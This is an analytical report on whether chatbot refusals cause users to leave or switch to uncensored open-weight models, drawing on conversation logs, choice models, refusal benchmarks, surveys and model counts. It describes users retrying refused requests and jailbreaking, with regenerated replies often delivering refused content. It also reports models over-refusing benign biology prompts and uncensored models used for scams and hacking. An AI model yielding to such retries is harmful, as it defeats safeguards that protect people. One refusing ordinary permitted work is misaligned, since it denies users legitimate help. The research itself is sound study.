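which is the average difference between the two, counting only conversations in which the model did refuse. Suppose a model refuses 100 requests and 15 of the users send another message. If 25 of them would have done so after an answer, the effect is −10 percentage points. The log contains the 15, but the 25 has to come from users who asked for similar things and got an answer.

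### From one pair to an estimate

The simplest method is to match each refusal with an answer to a nearly identical prompt. In two conversations, Vicuna-13b, a small open-weight chatbot, received an identical request for a speech of the kind gangsters give their younger brothers, "a little more violent". The user left after it refused in one conversation, but continued after it wrote the speech in the other. If continuing counts as 1 and leaving as 0, the difference for this pair is 0 − 1 = −1. One pair can't show that the refusal made the user leave, since people stop chatting for many reasons, but the other reasons should roughly balance out across hundreds of pairs.

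The prompts have to match in content as well as riskiness. When Kireyev paired prompts by their moderation scores alone, a request for Python code to "destroy world" was matched with a question about the facial nerve. He also converted each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and paired prompts whose lists were close. This makes the comparison better but discards most of the data, leaving 61 pairs from 537 refusals for Vicuna-13b.

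His main estimate uses every conversation. It needs two predictions for each one, both based on the prompt's content and moderation score:

- m, the chance that the user would send another message if the model answered;
- e, the chance that the model would refuse.

The estimated effect is then

(1 / number of refusals) × [sum of (Y − m) over refusals − sum of w(Y − m) over answers], where w = e / (1 − e).

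The first sum compares what users did after a refusal with what they would probably have done after an answer. The second sum checks m against what users did when they got an answer. The weight w is larger for answered prompts of a kind the model usually refuses, because those conversations are the most like the refused ones.

Kireyev examines one prompt that appeared ten times in the log. It asked GPT-4-Turbo for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotizes her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once.

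In one of the refused conversations, the prediction m was 0.293 and the user sent nothing more, so Y was 0 and Y − m was −0.293. In the answered conversation, m was 0.371 and the user also left, so Y − m was −0.371. The two predictions differ because Kireyev trained several models on different parts of the data, so that each prediction came from a model that hadn't been trained on that conversation. The chance of a refusal was 0.497, so the weight was 0.497 / 0.503, or about 0.99. Subtracting the weighted difference for the answered conversation from the difference for the refused one gives −0.293 + 0.367, or about +0.07.

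For this pair, the refusal seems to have caused no loss, since both users left. Across all 36,410 conversations with this version of the model, the result was a loss of 13.4 percentage points.

Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it can still estimate the effect correctly when one of its two predictions is wrong. If m is accurate, the errors in the second sum average out to about zero and the first sum gives the effect. If m is too high but the weights are accurate, the weighted answers resemble the refusals, so both sums contain the same error and it cancels.

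The method can give wrong results if the users differ in a way the matching misses. Someone practiced at writing jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules, might use a phrase that makes refusal more likely and also be unusually persistent, and the 1,024 numbers might not capture the phrase. Kireyev calculated how strong such a factor must be to overturn his matched comparisons. For 6 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset he relied on, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal. A weaker factor could overturn the other 7, often because they have few usable pairs.

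### How many more users stopped

Kireyev analyzed 19 combinations of model and dataset and found 13 of them precise enough to use. In seven, refusals clearly made users less likely to send another message, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The first two columns of figures below are derived from his estimates. "Risky" marks a WildChat sample he built entirely from prompts above the risk threshold.

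| Model and data | Would continue after an answer | Continued after a refusal | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, risky | 34% | 17% | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, Nov. 2023, risky | 27% | 14% | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | 30% | 18% | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, Jan. 2024, risky | 31% | 21% | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o, general WildChat | 18% | 10% | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
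| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | 30% | 22% | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| GPT-4o, risky | 10% | 7% | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini, risky | 15% | 10% | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) |
| Koala-13b, LMSYS | 11% | 8% | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) |
| GPT-4o-mini, general WildChat | 3% | 2% | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, risky | 2% | 1% | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) |
| Llama-13b, LMSYS | 8% | 8% | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, risky | 24% | 32% | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) |

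Most of these conversations would have ended after the first reply even if the assistant had answered. This is true even for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which has the largest loss. About two thirds of its users would have stopped after an answer, but a refusal halved the number who continued. In the other six clear cases, a refusal cut that number by roughly a quarter to a half.

About 8% of Koala-13b's users continued after a refusal, compared with roughly 29% after an answer, a raw gap of 21 points. But Kireyev estimates that only about 11% would have continued after an answer to prompts like those Koala refused. Adjusting for this shrinks the gap to 3 points.

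But the amount the gap shrinks depends on the method. Matching Koala's prompts by riskiness alone gave a loss of 16 points, and matching them by both riskiness and content gave a loss of nearly 11. His main estimate uses more of the data and is probably the best of the three, but Koala is only weak evidence that refusals have no effect.

The same goes for some of the other unclear results. Only about 2% of GPT-4.1-mini users would have sent another message even if the model had answered, so a refusal could drive almost nobody away. The result therefore does not show that users have learned to live with refusals, even though GPT-4.1-mini is the newest model in the table.

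The losses fall from 17.4 points to 9.8 across the three dated GPT-4 models, but this may not reflect progress, because different people used each model and the margins of error overlap.

For GPT-4o, a refusal seems to lower the chance that a user continues by 7.6 percentage points among general users but only 2.9 in the risky sample. Kireyev takes this as a sign that the effect depends on who the users are. Much of the difference arises because general users were almost twice as likely to continue after an answer. Relative to each group's rate after an answer, refusals cut continuation by 42% among general users and 29% in the risky sample.

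As a check, Kireyev repeated the analysis using a second program, WildGuard, to identify refusals. Six of the seven clear losses remained clear, but the loss for Vicuna-13b fell from 7.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The effect on a service as a whole is much smaller than the effect per refusal. In the general sample for GPT-4o, 540 of 14,848 conversations opened with GPT-4o refusing a prompt above the risk threshold. A loss of 7.6 points across those 540 comes to about 41 conversations cut short, or fewer than 3 in every 1,000 of all conversations in the sample.

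### Trying again

Users who continue after a refusal mostly ask again. Kireyev used a language model to sort the follow-up messages in all 13 combinations. His combined counts imply that out of every 1,000 conversations that opened with a refusal, about 137 continued. In about 70 of these, the user repeated or reworded the request. In about 23, the user tried to trick or pressure the model, for example by telling it to play a character with no rules. The user sent an empty message in about 18, changed the subject in about 12 and complained without trying again in about 10.

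People also repeat and refine their requests after getting an answer, so retrying isn't specific to refusals. But attempts to trick or pressure the model made up about 20% of written follow-ups to refusals, compared with 6.5% of written follow-ups to answers. Complaints made up 8% of written follow-ups to refusals and 1% of those to answers.

Retrying probably explains the odd result for GPT-3.5-turbo, whose users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. In that sample, 41% of the follow-ups were empty messages, which make the model produce another reply. Kireyev read some of these conversations and found that the new reply frequently contained what the model had just refused to write. GPT-3.5-turbo's refusals were also very short, typically about 60 characters, so users could retry quickly.

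Many of these users came back repeatedly, and near-identical prompts often came from the same person. One user pasted the same well-known jailbreak twice, leaving when the model refused it and continuing when the model accepted it. When Kireyev compared only prompts from different people, the apparent gain in his matched pairs fell from 7.0 points to 1.9, too small to distinguish from zero.

Users who retry a refused request on the same service have not moved to a model without safeguards. Their requests are still subject to the service's filters and monitoring, and the provider can see several attempts instead of one. But if a later attempt works, the refusal has not prevented the user from getting the response.

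Providers are partly responsible for users retrying blocked requests. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the moderation policies of 14 AI tools. All 14 prohibited users from getting around the restrictions, but only five clearly explained how to appeal without legal action, and most of those appeals were for suspended accounts, not blocked requests. DreamStudio, an image generator, told users who disliked its blurred images that "you can always try again with a different prompt".

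Refusals may also bother people less than the Arena votes suggest. Using LMSYS and WildChat, Liu and colleagues compared randomly chosen replies with replies that users went on to criticize or correct. Refusals were similarly common in both groups, at about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat. When people complained, it was usually about a bad answer. But this kind of study misses anyone who leaves without commenting, and Kireyev's results suggest that leaving is the more common reaction. With so few refusals in each sample, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

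### Where the others went

A user who sends no further message may have opened a new chat rather than left the service. This must be common in WildChat, because Kireyev's 20,690 conversations with GPT-4.1-mini came from only 1,017 internet addresses, or about 20 each.

In one pair of GPT-4-Turbo conversations, the same user sent the same question about a Second World War game twice in a month. The model refused once and answered once, and the user stopped after the refusal but continued after the answer. Kireyev's measure counts the refusal as losing a user, but the person may have gone straight to a new chat and got the answer there. On the LMSYS site, users could also pick a different model from a menu. The published data include no user identifiers, so nobody can trace who did so.

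Repeated failures might still drive people away. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot by Li, Yeh and colleagues, in which about 45% of long-term departures came after a single failure to make progress and 90% after three or fewer. But those failures were not refusals on principle, and a customer who gives up on a bank's chatbot can phone the bank. The figures also cover only people who left, so they don't show how many others had the same failures and stayed.

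In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had experienced refusals, and interviewed six users at length. One interviewee was furious when ChatGPT refused to continue, and felt he was losing a friend, but later decided that it had been right to send him for help. Another responded by switching from ChatGPT to Gemini, which also has safeguards. She said Gemini didn't go as deep as she wanted, but "at least it could guide me somehow". Interviews with six volunteers can't show how common either reaction is, and people seeking comfort may react differently from people who want code.

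The users in Kireyev's study were also unusual, since they wrote in English on free research sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. They had no subscription to cancel and little saved work to lose, so leaving was easier for them than for someone who uses ChatGPT every day at work. Most of the models they used date from 2023 and 2024.

The drop-off figures also don't set an upper limit on how many users move to uncensored models. The people most likely to install one may be those who rephrase a request, try a jailbreak, fail, and only then look for a model that won't refuse. In Kireyev's data, those users count as having stayed because they sent another message.

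## How refusals affect the choice between proprietary and open models

Kireyev measured a drop-off of 3 to 17 points on about half the models with precise estimates, but that measurement ends with the conversation, so it doesn't show which model a user picks next. Kireyev and Vitorino studied that choice using votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which also supplied Pasch's data. They estimated a discrete choice model, a standard economic method for inferring how much people value each feature of a product from the choices they make. Here the products are language models, and users weigh answer quality against the chance of getting no answer. The choice model also covers the earlier decision whether to send a risky prompt or a safe one.

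One study found that proprietary models, whose makers don't release the weights, give better responses and hold larger market shares, but also refuse more. Open models are weaker on average but can still compete for risky prompts, because proprietary models refuse so many of them. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, open models would lose that advantage, and the market could become more concentrated among proprietary companies.

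LMArena picks the two competing models at random, so these market shares are presumably predictions of what people would choose, not counts of customers.

This supports part of the displacement claim, since refusals seem to shift some demand for risky answers toward open models, at least as measured by votes.

### An example with invented numbers

The simplest discrete choice model is the logit. It gives each option a utility, U, which measures how attractive the option is on average, and assumes that individual choices vary randomly around that average. With two models, A and B,

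share choosing A = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B)),

where e is about 2.718. To include refusals, let

U = quality − (penalty × chance of refusal).

Suppose a strict model has a quality of 1.0 and a lax one 0.5, and each refusal lowers the user's utility by 2. If neither model refuses safe prompts, their utilities on those prompts are 1.0 and 0.5, and users choose the strict model about 62% of the time. On risky prompts, the strict model refuses 40% of the time and the lax one 10%. The utilities become 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the strict model's share falls to about 47%, even though its answers are better.

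If a rule made both models refuse 40% of risky prompts, the utilities would be 0.2 and −0.3, and the strict model would be back at 62%. It would also get 62% if both refused only 10%. In this example the better model gains from any common policy because the weaker one can no longer attract users by refusing less.

The overall effect depends on how people divide their requests. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, also builds a demand model from LMArena votes, and considers two extremes, in which users either pick the best model for each prompt or commit to one company for everything. If 5% of prompts are risky and users choose prompt by prompt, the strict model's total share falls only from 62.2% to 61.5%. Users who commit to one model barely react either. With these numbers, more than five sixths of a person's prompts would have to be risky before the lax model became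 the better choice.

Users can also give up, which the two-model version leaves out. The table adds this as a third option with a utility of 0 and covers only risky prompts. The last column shows how many requests get an answer, assuming nobody tries twice.

| Chance of refusal | Choose the better model | Choose the weaker model | Give up | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models 10% | 48.6% | 29.5% | 21.9% | 70% |
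| Better 40%, weaker 10% | 34.2% | 37.8% | 28.0% | 55% |
| Both models 40% | 41.2% | 25.0% | 33.8% | 40% |

When the better model becomes stricter, its share of users falls by about 14 points. About 8 of those points are users who switch to the weaker model, and 6 are users who give up. Although most of the lost users switch, the share of risky requests that get an answer still falls from 70% to 55%. Even if everyone the better model refused then asked the weaker one, that share would reach only about 67%.

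Kireyev and Vitorino look for the moderation policies that best balance safety against market concentration, and the last row shows this trade-off. Making the weaker model equally strict further reduces the number of requests answered and increases the better model's share.

The logit determines the split between switching and giving up by dividing departing users among the remaining options in proportion to their existing popularity. Real people may behave differently. A novelist might write the scene without help, while someone determined to get an answer would almost certainly try another model. Caoui's model is more flexible because it lets tastes differ between users and between prompts. For misuse, the difference between the novelist and the determined user matters more than the average, and the invented figures can't show it.

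### Open models that refuse more than closed ones

In the example the weaker model is also the more permissive one. Real open-weight models often are, but there are large exceptions.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 models as controllers for a care robot. The median safety violation rate was 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for the 26 proprietary ones. The entire middle half of the proprietary models fell below the open-weight median, so the gap did not come from a few unusually good models. But one older proprietary model, GPT-3.5-turbo, had a rate of 93.3%, about as bad as the worst open-weight models.

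Nous Research, which develops the open-weight model Hermes 4, measured refusals with a test called RefusalBench. Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Hermes 4 Technical Report*. They identified 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply was a refusal. A higher score generally means fewer refusals, but it is not a plain compliance rate, because models earned credit for refusing in three categories, among them suicide and self-harm.

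| Model | Can anyone download it? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4, reasoning | Yes | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | No | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4, not reasoning | Yes | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | Yes | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Yes | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 | No | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 5.6 |
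| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 4.8 |

OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models refused more than its hosted models did. A likely reason is that OpenAI can't filter or monitor what people do with a downloaded model, so it has to rely more on training the models to refuse. A user who switched from GPT-5 to gpt-oss to avoid refusals would get more of them. Grok 4's refusal rate was close to that of Hermes, but xAI hosts Grok, so a user who switched to it would still be using a hosted service.

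Nous Research promotes Hermes 4 as "neutrally-aligned" and had an interest in showing that its rivals refuse a lot. It also wrote the prompts itself, starting from requests that leading models tend to refuse, which partly explains those models' low scores. It doesn't explain why gpt-oss came last or why Grok did so well. The most informative comparison may be between Hermes 4 and Llama 3.1 405B, the model Nous Research built it from. Retraining raised the score from 21.7 to 57.1 with reasoning on, so how often an open-weight model refuses evidently depends on who trained it last.

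*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) supports this with a test on politically sensitive content. Llama 8B refused outright most often, while OLMo 7B and Mixtral 8x7B refused least, and all three are open-weight. Refusal rates seemed to depend on whether the developer had added explicit safety training. The number of parameters made no difference.

Newer figures come from an unrelated benchmark also named *RefusalBench*, in which Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on protein design, an ordinary part of biological research. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. Within each set, the kind of work stays the same but the target becomes riskier, for example from a human protein to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium to a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. Differences in refusals within a set should therefore reflect how the models react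 to the target.

Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The company that made a model predicted its refusal rate, but the country it came from did not, although much of the debate assumes that frustrated users will find Chinese models more obliging. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, with a wide margin of error (roughly 6 to 78) after accounting for the small number of models, four of them Anthropic's. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals had the same recorded reason, and Weidener and colleagues attribute them more to how the company serves its models than to the models themselves.

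Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* found that nine models reliably refused clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on benign ones ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Grok is proprietary, while Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, releases its K2 models as open weights. In this comparison, the proprietary model was far more useful to a legitimate biologist and no more permissive with dangerous requests.

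That complicates Kireyev and Vitorino's account, in which a company loses risky prompts because it is strict. Some of those prompts only look risky. A company that learned to recognize the harmless ones could win them back without answering anything dangerous, and Grok's results in biology suggest there is a lot of room to do this.

Hosted assistants also differ in how they respond to plainly harmful requests. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to write persuasive messages on subjects such as radicalization. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without a jailbreak. Someone whose request Claude refused could therefore get such a message from Gemini without installing an open model.

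These tests mostly query models through an API, the connection that software developers use. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) found systematic differences in how the same models are moderated through an API and through their web pages. The rates above may therefore differ from what a person would see in a chat window.

### What people use

Two surveys of US adults from early 2026 found that permissive services had attracted only a small part of the public, which suggests that refusals have not driven many people away.

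| Service | Ever use, Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) | Used in the past week, Ipsos (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 31% |
| Gemini | 24% | 21% |
| Copilot | 17% | 11% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 8% |
| Grok | 8% | 5% |
| Claude | 6% | 3% |
| Character.ai | 3% | 1% |
| DeepSeek | – | 1% |

DeepSeek offers its open-weight models through its own app, so even that 1% may include people whose chats the company can see. Another 2% in the Ipsos poll named some other service, and 49% had used none.

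Grok was the most permissive hosted model in the Hermes table, yet it had about a sixth as many weekly users as ChatGPT. Claude's share was also small, but it was growing. Epoch AI (2026), the research group that commissioned the Ipsos poll, reported Claude's weekly use at 3.0%, 4.4% and 4.3% across three waves in March and April, the only statistically significant rise among the services. In a separate Edison Research tracker, Claude rose from 4% in February to 9% in May, while Gemini rose from 25% to 38% (PPC Land, 2026).

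Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models at the end of 2025, the largest share of any company, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received almost 90%. Brookings cites these figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Claude's refusals in biology evidently did not stop Anthropic from growing, but most customers never ask Claude to design a protein binder, and the company might have grown faster with fewer refusals.

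Much of this use comes through products people already use, rather than from choosing between models. In the Ipsos poll, 47% of Gemini's users had seen an AI summary at the top of a Google search, and 61% of Copilot's had used it inside another Microsoft product such as Word. More than half of Meta AI's users had encountered it in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger. People who use an assistant this way are unlikely to compare refusal rates.

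Many users also don't use AI much. Of those who had used it that week, 34% had done so on only one day, and 62% had needed it for only one or two quick tasks on their busiest day. Besides refusals, users run into message limits. About a third said that at least once or twice a month they had to wait before they could send more messages. Someone who tries a second assistant may be doing so because they ran out of free messages on the first.

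Many people use more than one chatbot. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that about half of adults use chatbots, but the shares for individual services add up to 116%, so the average user must have tried at least two. This makes it more plausible that people would switch for a single awkward request than that they would switch completely.

The surveys can't rule out a small but important migration. Half a percent of US adults is more than a million people, but a poll of 2,000 would include only about ten of them. Someone who runs a model on a home computer also might not think of it as an AI service, and might not want to tell a pollster about it.

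### Why votes may overstate switching

On LMArena, little keeps users from abandoning a model that refuses, because the other model's reply is already on the screen and the models' names appear only after the vote. Caoui calls this a "frictionless setting, with no switching costs", and notes that the setting leaves out extras such as Gemini's links to Google search and Gmail.

Outside the arena, people who switch models can lose saved chats and subscriptions, and even a modest switching cost changes the invented example considerably. Suppose that everybody starts with the strict model and that moving to the lax one lowers utility by 1. On risky prompts, the utilities are then 0.2 for staying and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for moving, so 71% stay, compared with 47% when switching was free. On safe prompts, 82% stay, so refusals still have an effect, but the strict model keeps most of its users in both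 cases.

A person who trusts OpenAI more than an unfamiliar developer has another reason to stay with its models, but can't act on it in a blind vote. Users can be strongly attached to a particular model. Caoui mentions that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after releasing the more capable GPT-5, because users liked the older model's style. A blind vote also hides reasons to avoid open models, since a voter who would never install software from a Chinese company may vote for its model's reply.

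An arena voter chooses after seeing which model refused, while someone choosing an assistant for the month has to guess how often it will refuse. A person who rarely sends risky prompts may never learn which assistants refuse more often.

Caoui describes the arena's voters as researchers, engineers and other technically engaged early adopters, who may notice small differences that most people would miss. Coding and mathematics made up 21% of the English conversations in his data. These voters are also much more able than the average user to run a model at home, so the arena overrepresents the people most likely to switch to models without safeguards.

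Evidence from business customers suggests that people tend to keep using the same models even when switching is easy. Caoui cites work by Nagle and Yue on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one connection, where changing models can take a single line of code. Closed models dominated, and customers kept choosing them even when open ones were cheaper and performed better. Caoui also cites Demirer and colleagues, who found that most firms send the vast majority of their requests to one model. Neither finding is about refusals, and a firm whose work triggers them every day might behave differently.

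The votes could understate the appeal of permissive models in one respect. LMArena has released the full text of conversations from the site in public datasets. People who would be ashamed or afraid to have a request published have good reason to take it elsewhere, and they are also the people most attracted to a private model.

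## How many uncensored models there are and what they are used for

Polls of a few thousand people are too small to identify the few who run uncensored models at home, so researchers have counted the models available instead. Most are on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish one. The counts range from about 3,500 to almost 12,000, mainly because researchers counted different things.

### How researchers counted the models

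10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest a model is uncensored, including some in Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything 15 prolific accounts had published. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and discarded 30% as irrelevant. That left 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies. These copies are existing uncensored models that have been compressed or converted, usually to run on an ordinary computer. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgment, so its error rate is unknown.

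There are about 2.4 copies for each original model, but this ratio is weak evidence of demand because three accounts made 52% of the copies. The account that made the most, 2,905, runs a partly automated service and takes requests. The copies make the models harder to remove, since deleting an original does not delete its copies.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) classified 11,598 models as uncensored by tracing how models are related. A model is probably uncensored if it descends from a known uncensored model or was trained on a collection of harmful text. The researchers trained a program to make these inferences and applied it to 17,104 candidates. They then tested 84 of the models it picked out and judged all of them uncensored.

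Their definition is broader than the one used here because it covers any model without proper safeguards, whether or not somebody removed them. It includes base models, the raw versions that developers release before training them to refuse anything. The most downloaded model on the list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a base model. The oldest entries date from March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their publishers can't have been reacting to ChatGPT's refusals.

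About three quarters of the 11,598 models were compressed copies. Excluding them leaves roughly 2,950, close to 10a Labs' figure for original models.

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories (Hugging Face pages that usually hold one model each) by September 2025. The search terms included "uncensored" and "unsafe", but also "roleplay", which would catch fantasy-game models with unaltered safeguards. Sokhansanj filtered out other kinds of AI, such as image generators, but tested only 20 of the altered models. They complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, about four times the rate of the unaltered models in the comparison. Lin and colleagues got answers to 69% of harmful prompts from the models they tested, so "uncensored" models evidently still refuse quite often.

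Journalists have mostly counted uncensored models by their labels. In May 2026, Michigan Public reported 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 models had at least one of three labels for missing safeguards in July. These counts miss models whose publishers didn't use these labels.

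| Count | Up to | Total | Main reason it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 originals, 8,164 copies | Unchecked sorting by GPT-5 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598, mostly copies | Includes models that never had safeguards |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | 8,608, including copies | Includes role-play models |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Depends on publishers' labels |

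10a Labs' figure of 3,471 is probably the best estimate of how many distinct uncensored models people have made, but it is out of date. If people kept making them at the pace of early 2026, the total would have nearly doubled by December.

### Why downloads are not users

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads across 11,598 models, which implies about 179 million in total. This average overstates the audience of a typical model, because the ten most popular account for 47% of downloads. Seven of those ten are ordinary early releases from the Mistral, GPT-Neo and GPT-J series. Without the top ten, the average falls to about 8,100, and fewer than 8% of all the models had passed 10,000 downloads.

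Sokhansanj's list includes fewer base models, and its 8,608 repositories averaged about 5,000 downloads each, for a total of 43.1 million. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, had 38.4 million downloads by itself.

Even these smaller figures overstate the number of people, because Hugging Face counts downloads and doesn't publish the number of different users. Someone who rents a cloud computer may download the same model each time a new machine starts. Enthusiasts also try many models. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research by Choksi and colleagues that describes users of open models as "nomadic", moving on whenever a better one appears.

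Nobody knows how many people the 43 million downloads represent. An average of 20 downloads per person would mean about two million people, but if business servers and automated tests pushed the average up to 200, there would be only about 200,000.

Download counts can also understate use. A company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and people can get models from sources other than Hugging Face. About a tenth of the repositories in Sokhansanj's study had no download figures.

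Hosted uncensored models seem to be less common than downloadable ones. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found just one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter. But 10a Labs describes Venice.ai, a company that sells access to uncensored models alongside mainstream ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A user whose request was refused could switch to a service like that in minutes without installing anything.

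Many people run models with Ollama, a program that downloads and runs them, and some accidentally leave it open to the internet, where researchers can sometimes see which models are running. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a 293-day scan that found 175,000 such machines in 130 countries, 23,000 of which appeared consistently.

According to The Hacker News (2026), 201 of these machines were running "uncensored" instructions that remove safety guardrails. That is about one in 870, but TechInformed describes it as a minimum, since the researchers could read the instructions only on machines that exposed them. The figure also leaves out machines running an uncensored model without such instructions. The scan confirms that many people and companies run their own models, but it can't show how many of those models are uncensored.

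### What people do with them

Nobody can monitor a model on a home computer, so researchers have to infer how people use uncensored models from the software built on them, publishers' descriptions, and what people say online.

10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The rest included coding tools and adult role-play apps.

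The company classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. That share is worrying, but the category is broad. Besides hacking, fraud and malware, it covers any content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include some legal adult fiction. The company classed the other 75% as "ambiguous" and none as benign. A program that uses an uncensored model to summarize court records, because ordinary models refuse to process descriptions of violence, would presumably be classed as ambiguous too.

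Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review a smaller set of 229 GitHub applications. They judged most to be benign and 14 (about 6%) to be malicious. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling. The gap between this 6% and 10a Labs' 25% may partly reflect a real increase, since 10a Labs collected its data later. But 10a Labs also searched by type of application, not just by model name, which could have turned up more hacking tools, and the two teams clearly had different ideas of what counts as malicious.

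Few of these applications seem to be popular. GitHub users can star a project to show interest, and 10a Labs' 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. More than a third of the stars went to 109 applications, many of which are Chinese-language chatbots, built on one publisher's models. Some of their users may want to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors, in which case caution at OpenAI or Anthropic would do little to explain why they use these applications.

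Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 commercial websites ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play, the most common service, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Most of the 52 also let customers choose an ordinary model such as GPT-4o, so the same customer may well use both kinds.

Publishers described about 44% of the 11,598 models as producing uncensored content in general and 30% as suited to adult role-play. Only 7% of the descriptions mentioned unrestricted coding, and fewer than 4% mentioned offensive security. These figures may understate criminal use, because criminals can use general models and publishers have reasons not to advertise crime. Hugging Face bans models designed to break into systems, and Stokel-Walker reports that in October 2026 the company removed one marketed for cyberattacks, though similar ones stayed up.

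There is only a little direct evidence of criminal interest. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings involving uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other twelve, experienced users explained how to set up a model locally instead of paying for a criminal service. These counts don't show how many people read the instructions, which could be thousands or hardly any.

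Michigan Public describes two more cases. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's guardrails, and another recommended software for removing them. The second case is close to the displacement that critics describe, but this user already meant to commit a crime, and a less cautious assistant would have kept them only by helping with the scam.

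The same NPR report mentions lawful uses, such as police simulating a terrorist attack. Anecdotes can show that each of these uses occurs, but the share of each is unknown.

### Why the numbers have grown

The biggest jump in production came in November 2025, fairly clearly because new software had made it much easier to alter a model. 10a Labs found that publishers released about 89 original uncensored models a month from January 2024 to October 2025, and about 338 a month after that. None of October's models came from this software, but more than half of November's did. Users' frustration with ChatGPT or Claude may have been growing for years, but that is unlikely to explain such a sudden increase.

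The software may not explain all of the increase. If publishers used it for just over half of the 338 models a month, that leaves roughly 155, well above the old average of 89. Some of these may also have been made with the software, since a fifth of all originals carry no information about how they were made.

Original models increased fourfold, but total uploads, including copies, probably grew less. Lin and colleagues counted 872 new models in March 2025, and 10a Labs counted between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026, though their methods are too different for a precise comparison.

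People created about 30 of the GitHub applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the jump in the number of models, so that jump can't have started it. 10a Labs credits easier distribution, mainly through Ollama. The documentation of 43% of the applications mentions Ollama, compared with 14% that mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. A single family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, largely because Ollama's library offers it by default.

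Large cloud companies have also made it easier to run a model. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) notes that Amazon and DigitalOcean offer setups that install Ollama and a chat interface in one click.

10a Labs had no comparison group, though. If programmers built more AI applications of every kind in 2025, the number using uncensored models would have grown even if their share stayed the same. People also delete old projects, so a search in 2026 misses some from 2024, which makes growth look steeper than it was.

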